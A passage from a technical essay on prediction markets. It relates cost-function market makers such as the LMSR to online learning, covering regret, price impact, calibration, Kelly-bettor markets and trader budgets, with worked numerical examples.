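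It is a mild version of the sequence that defeated Follow the Leader. The buyer of No always arrives just after somebody has pushed No down, and a market maker that had kept the price at 0.50 throughout would have had no regret at all. (The bound above allows for $1 per trade. It has to cover markets with many outcomes, and traders who buy one outcome while selling another.)

If the trade size s and b are both fixed, the learning rate is fixed too, at s/b = 0.1 in the example. The standard bound for Weighted Majority, ηT + (log N)/η, is also linear in T if η never changes. To recover a bound that grows as √T, the sponsor would have to know roughly how many trades to expect and set b = s√(T/log N). For 10,000 trades of up to 10 shares on two outcomes, b would be about 1,200 and the worst-case loss $833. For a million trades, b would be about 12,000 and the worst-case loss $8,326. The doubling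 trick doesn't help much, because a real market would have to discard its prices at every restart.

Low regret therefore requires the market maker to risk money, whichever cost function C it uses. Abernethy and colleagues defined a market's depth as one over the largest curvature of C, so prices move more slowly in a deeper market. They proved that if each contract pays $1 on a single outcome, a market with depth of at least β everywhere has a worst-case loss of at least β/4. With two outcomes and b = 100, the LMSR and the quadratic market both have a depth of 200, so each has a worst-case loss of at least $50, and the quadratic market's is exactly $50.

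### Price impact

The traders paid the missing 25 cents. For any convex cost function, the cost of a trade splits into two parts:

C(q + r) − C(q) = p(q)·r + price impact.

The price impact is what a trader pays because her order moves the price against her. It is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function and its tangent, so it is never negative. Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues (2026) call it slippage in *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning*, and use it as one of the signals from which their market learns how much liquidity to offer.

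Adding up the split over all trades gives an exact relation:

regret on trades = market maker's loss if the outcome with the most shares happens + total price impact.

For the LMSR, the first term on the right is at most b log N, but the second can grow without limit. In the example, the first term is zero after each pair, while the second grows by 25 cents per pair. The market maker avoids unbounded losses because it charges for price impact, and the regret in Theorem 2 does not include that charge.

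A small purchase of s shares at price p has a price impact of about p(1 − p)s²/(2b). At a price of 0.50 with b = 100, that is 12.5 cents for 10 shares bought at once, but a total of about 1.25 cents for ten separate purchases of one share. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* uses this to derive the LMSR's worst-case loss from Weighted Majority. It cuts every order into pieces of at most ε shares and applies the Weighted Majority bound to the T pieces, which gives b log N + 4ε²T/b. Halving ε doubles the number of pieces but quarters ε², so the second term approaches zero as the pieces get smaller, leaving b log N.

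In that limit, the market and the learner match exactly. Nueve and Waggoner (2025), in *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets*, proved that the market maker's worst-case loss equals the regret of a continuous-time Follow the Regularized Leader, which updates its weights while a loss is still arriving. For the LMSR, this regret stays below b log N after any number of trades, but the result adds nothing to what the LMSR's bounded subsidy already implied. The bound is far better than the √T bound for an ordinary learner because the ordinary learner's task is harder. It has to commit to its weights before it sees the next loss, whereas a market maker reprices during the purchase.

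A market that doesn't charge traders for price impact can have a weaker guarantee on its sponsor's loss. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* describes such a market for bets on a ranking of n candidates, such as "candidate 3 finishes first or second". Exact LMSR prices for these bets are #P-hard to compute, which makes them impractical for long rankings. The paper's approximate version keeps an n × n table with the price of each candidate in each position. After a purchase, it multiplies the affected prices by e^(shares/b), then rescales rows and columns until each adds up to 1. Traders pay the posted price for each small piece of their order, so the regret is money the sponsor actually loses. The bound on this loss is close to bn log n if the pieces are tiny, but for pieces of any fixed size it grows without limit as trading continues.

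### Replacing price impact with a fee

Nueve and Waggoner also used the split to design a new kind of market. It keeps the rule that turns shares into prices but replaces the price impact with a fee of (L/2)‖r‖², where ‖r‖² is the sum of the squared numbers of shares in the trade. L is large enough that the fee is never below the price impact. For the LMSR's cost function, they use L = 1/b.

The new fee changes how far a trader goes. In an LMSR, a trader with belief μ moves the prices all the way to μ. In the new market, her expected profit from a trade r is (μ − p)·r − (L/2)‖r‖², and she does best with

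r = (μ − p)/L.

The trader buys in proportion to the gap between her belief μ and the price p(q), and stops before the price reaches her belief. Her trade moves the share list from q to q − (p(q) − μ)/L, which is exactly one step of gradient descent on C(q) − μ·q. That function is lowest where the prices equal μ. Measuring the size of her trade r with a different norm gives other steepest-descent methods. The market maker still maps trades to prices as Follow the Regularized Leader does, and the gradient descent comes from the traders' choices.

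If b = 100, then L = 0.01. A trader who gives Yes a 0.8 chance when the price is 0.50 buys 30 Yes shares and sells 30 No shares. At posted prices the purchase and the sale cancel out, so she pays only the $9.00 fee, compared with $4.43 for the same trade in an LMSR. Her trade raises the price to 0.646. Three more traders with the same belief would raise it to 0.713, 0.747 and then 0.767.

| | Ordinary cost function | Smooth quadratic market |
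| --- | --- | --- |
| Sure profits for traders | None | None |
| Worst-case loss | At most B | No higher, for any given sequence of trades |
| One trade brings the price to the trader's belief | Yes | No |
| A series of traders with one shared belief | Price reaches it at once | Price tends to it; bound on the squared gap falls as 1/t |
| Splitting an order changes its cost | No | Yes |

The comparison of losses follows from the size of the fee, since the market maker collects at least as much on every trade. But the comparison assumes the same trades in both markets, and traders who face a higher fee will trade less, so we can't use it to determine which market would cost a sponsor less in practice.

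The last row of the table matters because the fee depends on the square of the order. The trader above would pay $6.73 instead of $9.00 if she split her order in two, and her total cost would approach the LMSR's $4.43 if she split it into smaller and smaller pieces. Nueve and Waggoner's traders each optimise a single trade without planning to return, but a trader who can return as often as she likes could move the price to her belief for about what an LMSR would charge.

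The convergence result also requires all traders to hold the same belief. Nueve and Waggoner leave the case of differing beliefs to future work. They found in simulations that traders with small budgets still bring the price to their shared belief, but more slowly, and they show the same for markets where people can buy but not sell. They could prove only that a version that adapts its liquidity to trading volume offers no sure profits.

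None of this lowers the regret on a given set of trades. If traders again buy 10 Yes and 10 No shares in turn, with b = 100, each trader pays the posted price for the shares plus a 50-cent fee. The market maker now collects $10.75 per pair of trades and earns 75 cents whichever outcome happens. But its posted prices haven't changed, so its regret still rises by 25 cents per pair.

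## What low regret on trades says about the probability of the event

A market's regret can be low because the sponsor scaled b to the expected number of trades or because the orders happened to be easy. In step 3, we infer from low regret that the market's price is a good probability for the event. This is the weakest step in the argument because regret depends only on the trades, so it is the same whether or not the event happens.

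### The comparator is the most-bought outcome

The regret on a market's trades, maxᵢ qᵢ − Σₜ pₜ·rₜ, is the number of shares sold of the most-bought outcome minus the value of all the orders at posted prices. The most-bought outcome is therefore the comparator. Anyone with a list of the trades can compute this regret when trading stops, before the event takes place.

In the first LMSR example, two traders bought 50 and then 88.63 Yes shares, raising the price from 0.50 to 0.80. At posted prices their shares were worth 0.50 × 50 + 0.622 × 88.63 = $80.17, so the regret is 138.63 − 80.17 = $58.46. Suppose exactly these trades take place in two worlds, one where Yes happens and one where No happens.

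| | Yes happens | No happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final Yes price | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Comparator | Yes | Yes |
| Regret on trades | $58.46 | $58.46 |
| Traders' total profit | $47.00 | −$91.63 |
| Log loss of the final price | 0.22 | 1.61 |

A tighter bound on the regret wouldn't help, because it would hold in both worlds. The first step of Chen and Vaughan's proof replaces the market maker's payout on the actual outcome with its payout on the most-bought outcome, because the bound on the sponsor's loss must hold whichever outcome occurs.

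Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2013) write in *Efficient Market Making via Convex Optimization, and a Connection to Online Learning* that learning and market making have "very different semantics" but "nearly identical syntax". The goal in learning is to keep the losses small, whereas people use a prediction market to learn about an event, such as whether it will rain, and the trades are at best evidence about that.

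### A steady 60/40 split

Suppose people arrive one at a time and each buys one share, whatever the price. 60% buy Yes and 40% buy No. If the market learns a distribution from its trades, we might expect it to learn a probability of 0.60 for Yes.

Low regret on trades does not show how probable the event is. An LMSR price depends only on the difference between the numbers of Yes and No shares sold. Suppose b = 100 and the market has sold 200 more Yes shares than No shares after 1,000 trades. The Yes price is then 1/(1 + e^(−2)) = 0.88. If the difference grows to 2,000 shares after 10,000 trades, the price is within about two billionths of 1.

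Changing b doesn't fix this. The value that gives the √T regret bound for 1,000 one-share trades is about 38, which would put the price at 0.995. A b of 4,933 would put the price at 0.60 after 10,000 trades, but only by coincidence, because the same b would put it at 0.55 after 5,000 trades and 0.69 after 20,000.

The cause is the kind of loss that the algorithm minimises. When someone buys Yes, the No expert has a loss of 1, and the other way round. After 1,000 trades the Yes expert has lost 400 and the No expert 600, so a learner who had kept a fixed weight p on Yes would have lost

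400p + 600(1 − p) = 600 − 200p.

This is a straight line in p, so it is lowest at one end. Regret compares the market with the best single outcome, but comparing it with the best fixed distribution would give the same result, because that distribution puts all its probability on Yes. The regularizer only delays the move to that end, because the losses keep growing and the penalty doesn't.

Under log loss, by contrast, the learner's loss is −log p for each Yes purchase and −log(1 − p) for each No purchase, so the best fixed p is exactly the observed frequency of Yes purchases.

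| Fixed weight on Yes | Linear loss, 1,000 trades | Log loss, 1,000 trades |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 500 | 693 |
| 0.60 | 480 | 673 |
| 0.88 | 424 | 927 |
| 1.00 | 400 | infinite |

A learner with this loss could use Laplace's rule and predict (Yes purchases so far + 1)/(purchases so far + 2). Its final prediction would be 0.5998, and its total log loss would be only about 3.2 higher than that of the best fixed probability.

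An LMSR applies the logarithmic score to the event's result to settle what traders earn, not to their orders, so being built on that score is no reason for it to use log loss on the orders. A learner that estimated the frequency of Yes orders would learn only how often people buy Yes, which may differ from the probability that Yes happens. Learning that probability from frequencies requires results from many events. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) measures regret this way, using log loss on a sequence of actual outcomes.

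The market's regret in the 60/40 example is low. If the orders repeat a pattern of three Yes and two No, the regret is about $58 after 1,000 trades and $71 after 10,000, or 0.7 cents per trade. A market maker that posted 0.60 throughout would have had a regret of $800 after 10,000 trades, which is $729 worse by the theorem's measure.

That result makes sense from the sponsor's perspective. If the sponsor had kept the price at 0.60, it would have sold 6,000 Yes shares at 60 cents and 4,000 No shares at 40 cents, collecting $5,200. If the event happened, it would owe $6,000 and lose $800, and that loss would keep growing as trading continued. To limit its loss, a market maker has to keep raising the price of whatever people keep buying, even if the price was right initially.

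### When every trader is wrong

The third case is simpler. A thousand people each buy one Yes share, and then No happens.

With b = 100, the Yes price ends at 0.99995, and the traders have paid $930.69 for worthless shares. The log loss of the final price is 10, compared with 0.69 for a price that had stayed at 0.50. The regret is about $69.56, or 7 cents per trade, and another 9,000 such purchases would lower the average to 0.7 cents. The market has done very well as a learning algorithm, because the Yes expert never had a loss and the weights moved quickly to Yes.

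No algorithm that uses only the trades could have done better both in this world and in the one where the same thousand buyers were right, so this case doesn't count against the LMSR in particular. The inference in step 3 fails because a guarantee for every possible sequence of trades also covers sequences that carry no information about the event.

In the last two examples, people buy regardless of the price. Someone who believes Yes has a 0.60 chance instead buys Yes shares only until the price reaches 0.60. If the price starts at 0.50, that takes 40.5 shares. A thousand more people with her belief would then find nothing worth buying. If the price were 0.88, she would buy No shares and push it back down. The price stays at 0.60 because of how she responds to prices, and the theorem does not model that response.

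When Chen and Vaughan introduce market scoring rules, they write that traders revise their beliefs as they watch the market, and that the market's distribution should eventually converge to the beliefs of the population. Their theorem does not rely on this expectation. Hu and Storkey (2014), in *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning*, distinguish their approach from Chen and Vaughan's, which analysed only the market mechanism. Hu and Storkey gave each trader a rule for choosing what to hold, which allowed them to work out what the market as a whole optimises.

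Even if each trader stops trading when the price matches their belief, the price can be a poor estimate of the event's probability. If they all believe the probability is 0.60 and the sensible estimate given the available evidence is 0.20, the price will settle at 0.60.

### Regret, calibration and accuracy

People use "accurate" for several properties of a market price, and regret on trades is none of them.

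| Property | Meaning | What it takes to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low regret on trades | Posted prices did nearly as well on the orders as the best fixed outcome | A record of the trades |
| Calibration | Of all events priced at 0.70, about 70% happen | Results of many events |
| Accuracy on one event | The price gave the actual outcome a high probability | One result |
| Convergence to a true distribution | The price approaches the true probability as trades accumulate | A model or simulation with a known true probability |

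Low regret doesn't guarantee calibrated prices. Suppose a sponsor runs 1,000 of the 60/40 markets, each with 10,000 trades, on events that each have a 0.60 chance of happening. Every market posts a price of almost 1, but about 400 of the events don't happen. The average log loss is about 8, compared with 0.67 if every market had posted 0.60.

A price can also be accurate without low regret. In the earlier example, where traders alternated between buying 10 Yes shares and 10 No shares, regret grew without limit, by 25 cents with every pair of trades. If the event was a fair coin toss, the price was never more than 0.025 from the true probability.

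Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a forecast is useful. If it rains on 50 of 100 days, a forecaster who posts 0.50 every day is perfectly calibrated. So is one who posts 0.90 on 50 days, of which 45 are rainy, and 0.10 on the other 50, of which 5 are rainy. Only the second forecaster is much help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and her average log loss is 0.33, compared with 0.69 for the first.

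Accuracy on one event is weak evidence of whether the forecast was reasonable. A price of 0.70 on something that doesn't happen gets a log loss of 1.20, but 0.70 may still have been the best forecast anyone could make. Checking this would require the true probability, and *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* notes that nobody can observe it in most markets. In practice, researchers average scores over many events, which measures how good the market's forecasts are as a group.

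### What the learning view offers a designer

A defender of the learning view can reasonably reply that no mechanism can extract information that the orders don't contain, so a guarantee that holds for every sequence of orders can't ensure an accurate price. It can still ensure that the market maker behaves sensibly whoever trades. Low regret and a bounded subsidy hold even when traders follow the herd, act foolishly or try to exploit the market maker, whereas theories of rational expectations may fail when their assumptions about traders are wrong.

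I think this reply succeeds as a defence of the design, but it gives up the claim that low regret explains accuracy. The subsidy can also be bounded without learning theory, because scores cancel between successive traders. The learning view adds an explanation of what the function R does and methods for choosing and computing it.

The first benefit is that prices are stable. In an LMSR with b = 100, buying one share never moves the price by more than 0.0025. Chen and Vaughan suggest that interpreting R as a regularizer can help a designer match markets to assumptions about traders.

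A designer also has to decide how precisely the price should reflect beliefs. When people can trade only whole shares, someone whose belief lies between the sale price and the purchase price of one share has no reason to trade. Abernethy and colleagues call this information loss. In an LMSR at 0.50 with b = 10, people with beliefs between about 0.488 and 0.512 have no reason to trade, and the worst-case loss is $6.93. Raising b to 100 narrows that range to about 0.499 to 0.501 but increases the worst-case loss to $69.31.

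The practical gain is largest for events with very many outcomes. Ten horses can finish in 3,628,800 orders. Yahoo!'s LMSR-based play-money market, Predictalot, took bets on a basketball tournament with 2⁶³ possible results. It estimated prices by sampling, which can give two different quotes for the same bet, and traders can exploit the difference. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020) warns that such approximation errors can cost a market maker a large or even infinite amount.

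Abernethy and colleagues handle such events by offering a manageable number of contracts and solving the same problem as before, the maximum of p·q − R(p), over the possible prices of those contracts. For a race they might offer a contract on every pair of horses, such as "A beats B". Exact LMSR prices are #P-hard to compute here too, and the exact set of consistent prices is also too complicated to work with. They replace it with a somewhat larger set that simple rules define:

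- No price is negative.
- The prices of "A beats B" and "B beats A" add up to 1.
- For any three horses, the prices of "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" add up to at least 1.

The last rule prevents all three of those bets from being priced at 0.10, because at least one must win and together they would cost only 30 cents. For ten horses, there are 45 pairs to price and 240 rules about triples, instead of 3.6 million finishing orders.

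The larger set includes some price lists that no probability distribution could produce, so traders can sometimes make a sure profit. This doesn't raise the sponsor's worst-case loss, because the traders who moved the market to those prices have already paid for that profit. Finding these opportunities is also computationally hard in general. If the set instead leaves out the payoffs of some possible outcome, traders can make the sponsor lose without limit.

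The same method covers events with infinitely many outcomes. To forecast where a falling satellite will land, Abernethy and colleagues use three contracts, one for each coordinate of the landing point. The prices give an average location rather than a distribution. If traders thought the satellite equally likely to land at either pole, the prices would be the coordinates of the centre of the Earth.

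*Low-Crossing Spanning Paths via Quasi-Uniform Sampling and their Applications* (2026) builds on a proof that computationally efficient market making for two specific cost functions is equivalent to two classical data-structure problems.

Learning methods can also set the liquidity. Nueve and colleagues designed a market that mixes several cost functions and shifts weight between them as trading changes. Its regret is measured against the best sequence of liquidity levels in hindsight. In their simulation, long runs of orders in one direction made the market less liquid, so each share moved the price further. This would have happened whether the orders came from informed traders or from traders copying one another, because the algorithm's signal contains only price impact and the market maker's exposure. The paper lists the link between that signal and information aggregation as future work.

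These benefits are specific to markets that set their prices from trades. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that prices on an order book may change without any trade, because people can withdraw or revise their offers when news arrives.

### What one market does guarantee about its result

The event's result does determine one quantity, the traders' combined profit. In an LMSR it is

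b log(final price of the actual outcome / its initial price).

Traders as a group make money only if the final price of the actual outcome is higher than its initial price. This holds for any traders and any sequence of trades.

For other scoring rules, the traders profit exactly when the final prices score higher than the initial ones. With three outcomes and the quadratic rule, the price of the outcome that happens can rise without the score rising. Suppose the prices start equal and end at (0.40, 0.58, 0.02), and the first outcome happens. Its price has risen from 0.33, but with b = 100 the traders lose $3.01 because the 0.58 on the second outcome lowers the quadratic score.

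The sponsor's loss also measures how well the final prices predicted the outcome. In an LMSR that starts with equal prices, this loss is b log N minus b times the log loss of the final price, so the sponsor pays the full subsidy of b log N only if the final price of the actual outcome is 1. Abernethy and colleagues proved a more general version, in which the bound on the sponsor's loss falls as the final prices get further from the result.

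The link between profit and accuracy depends on price impact. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* shows that the expected profit of a particular betting strategy equals the forecaster's advantage in score over the market, plus a bonus for disagreeing with it, minus price impact. Suppose the market price is 0.50, the true chance is 0.60 and a forecaster believes 0.90, so her forecast is worse than the market's. If she could buy 219.7 shares at a constant 50 cents, she would still expect to make $21.97, because she is on the right side of the price. In an LMSR with b = 100, buying those shares raises the price to 0.90 and costs an extra $51.08 in price impact, so she expects to lose $29.11. In any cost-function market, the bonus and the price impact cancel exactly, so expected profit equals the advantage in score.

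The same accounting works across many markets. Suppose a sponsor runs 200 two-outcome LMSRs with b = 100, each starting at 0.50, and loses an average of $20 per market. The average log loss therefore fell by 20/100 = 0.20, from 0.69 at the starting prices to 0.49 at the final prices. The sponsor can't calculate this from the regret on trades.

The guarantee covers only the final price, though, and traders may move that price late. As votes come in on election night, traders will push the winner's price close to 1 and as a group collect nearly all of the $69.31, even if the price was 0.30 a week earlier. Those who lowered it from 0.50 to 0.30 lose $51.08 between them, and those who then raised it from 0.30 make nearly $120.40.

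## Markets that learn from outcomes by moving money between traders

People who forecast well in a betting market get richer, and richer people can place larger bets. Over a long series of events, money moves towards the better forecasters, and so does influence over the price. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* turns this into a guarantee about what actually happens, which low regret on trades can't provide. But the guarantee belongs to a different market, one with no market maker, and the learning works differently:

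| | Cost-function market | Market of Kelly bettors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Trades in one market | Results of many events |
| Experts | Outcomes | Traders |
| Weights | Prices | Traders' shares of all the money |
| What changes the weights | The cost function | Winning and losing bets |
| Loss | Linear | Log loss |
| Bound on regret | √(2BφT) | log(1/w), where w is a trader's starting share of the money |

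### Kelly betting

A bettor who only wants to maximise her expected profit should stake everything she has on any favourable bet. If she does this repeatedly, she will almost certainly go bankrupt. Staking a small fixed sum is safer, but her bets don't grow with her wealth. Kelly betting avoids both problems by maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which also maximises its long-run growth rate.

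Suppose the price of Yes is m and a trader believes the chance of Yes is p. If p is above m, she spends a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of her wealth on Yes shares. If p is below m, she spends a fraction (m − p)/m on No shares. With $100, a belief of 0.60 and a price of 0.50, she spends $20 on 40 Yes shares and ends up with $120 if the outcome is Yes or $80 if it is No.

Those two amounts are 100 × 0.60/0.50 and 100 × 0.40/0.50. In general, a Kelly bettor's wealth is multiplied by

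the probability she gave to the actual outcome / the price of that outcome.

### The price is an average weighted by wealth

With no market maker, every Yes share needs a buyer of the matching No share. Let wᵢ be trader i's share of all the money and pᵢ her belief. Her net demand for Yes shares is proportional to

wᵢ(pᵢ − m) / [m(1 − m)],

where a negative number means that she buys No. The market-clearing price is the one at which these demands add up to zero. Since the wᵢ sum to 1, this gives

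m = Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ.

The price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If two traders have $50 each, and one gives the event a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.3, the price is 0.55. The first trader buys 50.5 shares that pay out if the event happens, and the second buys 50.5 shares that pay out if it doesn't.

| | Money of the trader who believes 0.8 | Money of the trader who believes 0.3 | Clearing price |
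| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the event | $50.00 | $50.00 | 0.550 |
| After a Yes | $72.73 | $27.27 | 0.664 |
| After a No | $22.22 | $77.78 | 0.411 |

The price for the next event has changed exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes, although neither trader has changed her mind. If we treat wᵢ as the prior probability that trader i's belief is right, then the posterior probability after a Yes is wᵢpᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ. The denominator is m, so the posterior is wᵢpᵢ/m, which is also her new share of the money.

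### The guarantee about outcomes

Let L be the total log loss of the market's prices over T events, and Lᵢ the total log loss of trader i's beliefs. Each event multiplies her wealth by the ratio of her probability to the market's, so after T events her share of the money is

wᵢ e^(L − Lᵢ).

Nobody can own more than all the money, so this is at most 1. Taking logarithms gives

L ≤ Lᵢ + log(1/wᵢ).

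If 100 traders start with equal wealth, each trader's share wᵢ is 1/100 and log(1/wᵢ) is about 4.6. The market's total log loss is at most that much higher than the best trader's, however many events there are. Over 1,000 events, the difference averages at most about 0.0046 per event. The bound holds even if traders change their beliefs between events and an adversary chooses the results.

Since the shares add up to 1, e^(−L) = Σᵢ wᵢ e^(−Lᵢ). The bound can be loose because it keeps only one term of this sum. If ten of the 100 traders tie for the lowest loss, the excess is at most log 10, or about 2.3.

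For a single event, though, the bound is nearly useless. If the best of the 100 traders gave the actual outcome a 0.90 chance, the bound guarantees only that the price was at least 0.009.

### Simulations with full and cautious bets

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* simulates 100 Kelly bettors who start with equal wealth and hold fixed beliefs drawn at random between 0 and 1. They bet on 150 events, each with a true chance of 0.5. The price follows the observed frequency of the event very closely.

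After 15 events, of which 10 had happened, the traders with beliefs near 2/3 were the richest. The spread of wealth across beliefs matched a Beta(11, 6) distribution, which is what Bayes' rule gives someone who starts out thinking all probabilities are equally likely. The mean of that distribution is 11/17, or 0.647, which is also the prediction of Laplace's rule. So a market whose traders never change their beliefs can produce the same price as a single learner who updates by Bayes' rule.

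Many gamblers stake only part of the Kelly amount because the full amount makes their wealth swing too much. Staking a fraction c of it is equivalent to full Kelly betting with the belief

c × own belief + (1 − c) × market price,

so a cautious bettor acts as if she partly trusted the market. When the 100 simulated traders staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price no longer settled down. It stayed volatile and closely followed a discounted frequency, in which each result counts 0.96 times as much as the one after it. A result from 17 events ago then has half the weight of the latest one. (The 0.96 was tuned by hand to fit the simulation, so it isn't a prediction of the theory.)

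The volatility comes from disagreement among the traders who hold money. If V is the variance of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, a Yes outcome raises the price by cV/m. With full Kelly bets, traders with one belief soon hold most of the money, so V shrinks and new results hardly move the price. With smaller bets, wealth stays spread out and the price keeps reacting to new results. The guarantee also weakens, from log(1/wᵢ) to log(1/wᵢ)/c. For 100 equally rich traders who stake a fifth of the Kelly amount, the bound rises from 4.6 to 23.

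### When the best trader isn't good

The bound compares the market with its best trader, who may be a poor forecaster. Kets, Pennock and colleagues proved in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* that if all traders are Kelly bettors with fixed beliefs, the price converges to the belief of the trader with the lowest expected log loss. In one of their examples, the true chance is 0.6, the two traders believe 0.3 and 0.8, and the price converges to 0.8.

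With equal starting wealth, this market's predictions get worse as it learns. Its first price is 0.55, which has an expected log loss of 0.68. When the price reaches 0.8, the expected log loss is 0.78, worse than the 0.69 for a price fixed at 0.50. The guarantee still holds, because the trader who believes 0.8 does no better than the market. The 100 simulated traders avoided this problem because their beliefs covered the whole range from 0 to 1, so some were bound to be close to the true probability.

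When Kets and colleagues had both traders stake only 1% of the Kelly amount, neither went broke, and over 100,000 events the average price came to match the true chance of 0.6. If the price is below 0.6, the buyer of Yes makes money on average, which pushes the price up, and the reverse happens above 0.6. They conjecture, but did not prove, that this holds in general as bets become very small. For bets of ordinary size, *Far from the madding crowd* (Bottazzi and Giachini, 2019) found that prices generally do not converge to the true probabilities, even on average. But as long as more than one trader survives, the average price is closer to the truth, measured by information loss, than any single trader's belief.

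### The other assumptions

The assumption of log utility is weaker than it looks. The proof uses only trader i's own bets, so the other traders can behave as foolishly as they like. But the best forecaster has to be a Kelly bettor herself. If she bets too timidly or too wildly, the money may go to a Kelly bettor with a worse record, and the market's loss can exceed hers by any amount. (Some other utility functions also make wealth follow Bayes' rule if the market's payoffs are changed to suit them, as Storkey, Millin and Geras (2012), in *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets*, showed.)

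Traders don't all have to bet on every event. Someone who sits out an event keeps her money, as she would if she had agreed with the price, so the bound holds for the events she did bet on. New deposits weaken the bound slightly. If other people's deposits double the total amount of money, the bound rises by log 2, or 0.69. A good forecaster who withdraws her winnings does more harm, because she then has less influence on the price.

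Starting wealth matters most when people bet on only a few events. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examined 3.1 million wallets on Polymarket and found that the top 1% accounted for 79.2% of financial participation. It warns that large stakes don't necessarily mean better information. If wealth were divided the same way, log(1/w) would average about 10.6 for a wallet of average wealth in the top 1% and 16.5 for one among the rest. Over 10,000 events either number is negligible, but over ten events even the smaller one allows an extra log loss of about 1 per event.

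Elections are a hard case because they are too rare for past results to have corrected the traders' weights much. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) models an election market's price as an average of traders' beliefs, weighted by the dollars each trader commits. If traders forecast from their own political leanings, the distortion depends on how strongly those leanings affect their beliefs and how far the traders, weighted by money, differ from the electorate. The price can still be good when traders are unrepresentative, if those with most of the money forecast impartially.

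The proof's price-taking assumption, that each trader ignores her own effect on the price, is harder to defend. It is reasonable when each of 100 traders has 1% of the money, but as the market learns, the money becomes concentrated among a few traders, who can then move the price considerably. The theory also requires that traders keep disagreeing, because this market has no subsidy to give them another reason to trade.

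The proof fails in two places when there is a market maker. The market maker's subsidy adds money to the system, and its price rises as a trader buys, so her wealth is no longer multiplied by the ratio of probability to price. In an LMSR with b = 100 and a price of 0.50, a Kelly bettor with $100 and a belief of 0.60 would stop buying when the price reached about 0.55.

### Budgets in a market with a market maker

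If traders in an LMSR have unlimited money, each can move the price to her belief no matter how often she has been wrong. When budgets are limited, a trader's record affects her influence, because her past gains and losses change how much money she has to move the price.

*Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues, 2014) studies traders who carry a budget from one market to the next. A trader who can't afford to move the market all the way to her belief buys only the fraction of the shares that she can pay for. In a market based on the logarithmic score, her profit is proportional to how much her trade reduces the log loss. Her budget can never fall below zero, so her starting budget limits the total harm she can do. In an LMSR with b = 100, a trader who starts with $50 can add at most 0.5 to the total log loss over the whole series of events.

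The result for good traders is less secure. The paper proves that a trader whose belief differs from the price expects to make a profit, and concludes that informed traders will eventually have enough money to trade freely. But the proof uses the trader's own belief to calculate the expected profit, so a badly mistaken trader expects to profit too. The conclusion follows only if traders form their beliefs correctly from their information.

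It also matters whether several traders with small budgets can move prices as far as one trader with their combined budget. In a two-outcome LMSR with b = 100 and a price of 0.50, a trader with $50 who believes 0.90 can raise the price to 0.697. A second trader with the same budget and belief can then raise it to 0.816, as far as one trader with $100 could. This is automatic with two outcomes but not with more. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (Devanur, Dudík and colleagues, 2015) proved that the LMSR always has this property and that the quadratic rule does not. With more than two outcomes, a limited budget can also make a trader move prices in a direction that isn't towards her belief.

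### A learning algorithm built from a market

Kutty and Sami (2011), in *Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets*, used budgets to design a learning algorithm. The algorithm forecasts a series of items from data that people report one after another. Some of these people are honest, while others are attackers who can see the earlier reports before choosing their own. The algorithm simulates a market as follows:

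1. Each person has a reputation r, which gives her an influence of e^r/(1 + e^r), a number between 0 and 1.
2. When she reports a data point, the algorithm updates its forecast by that fraction of a full data point.
3. When the truth about the item comes out, the algorithm calculates how much her report improved the log score and adjusts her reputation accordingly.

A trader gets credit only for the change she made, so copying an earlier report earns no credit. Kutty and Sami compare the algorithm with one that is given the identities of the honest people and makes the best use of all their data. This is a tougher comparison than the best single trader, since a market could match that trader and still do poorly if the trader is mediocre. They prove a bound on the regret that grows with the number of people but not with the number of items.

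The starting reputation involves a trade-off. At the highest learning speed that the paper allows, the bound contains the following terms (before a common scaling factor):

| Starting reputation | Each honest person | Each attacker | 1,000 attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 81 | 5.5 | 5,545 |
| −5 | 173 | 0.05 | 54 |

A low starting reputation protects the forecast from someone who opens a thousand accounts, but it also makes the algorithm use less of what honest newcomers report.

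The proof requires that the algorithm receive the true parameter of the distribution after each item, which is stronger feedback than a prediction market gets. For a coin flip, the algorithm would receive the coin's exact bias, while a market would receive only the result of the flip. The algorithm must also start from the correct prior. For the case where the parameter is not revealed, Kutty and Sami proved separate limits on the damage from attackers and on the amount of honest data wasted, but they left open whether the two limits could be combined into a regret bound.

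### When the traders are learning too

The traders so far have had fixed beliefs, or beliefs that changed in an unspecified way. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies what happens when traders use learning algorithms. The traders are price-takers who want their wealth to grow as fast as possible, as in the Kelly market. Each trader's regret is its log loss minus that of the best fixed forecast in hindsight.

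If two traders start with equal wealth, the ratio of their wealth after any number of events is e raised to the difference between their regrets. A trader therefore survives only if her regret stays within a constant of every rival's, and it isn't enough for her average regret per event to approach zero.

Suppose one trader always forecasts 0.60 and another uses Laplace's rule, and exactly 60% of the events happen. The first trader has zero regret.

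| Events | Total regret of Laplace's rule | Regret per event | First trader's wealth relative to the second's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3.25 | 0.0032 | 26 times |
| 10,000 | 4.40 | 0.00044 | 81 times |
| 1,000,000 | 6.70 | 0.0000067 | 814 times |

The second trader's forecasts become almost perfect, but her share of the money still goes to zero because she never recovers what she lost while learning and keeps losing a little more. Easley and colleagues proved that the same thing happens to any trader whose regret keeps growing if she competes with a Bayesian whose finite list of possible models includes the true one. The Bayesian's expected regret stays below a constant. The slower learner's losses don't harm the price, since the money goes to someone whose forecasts have been better.

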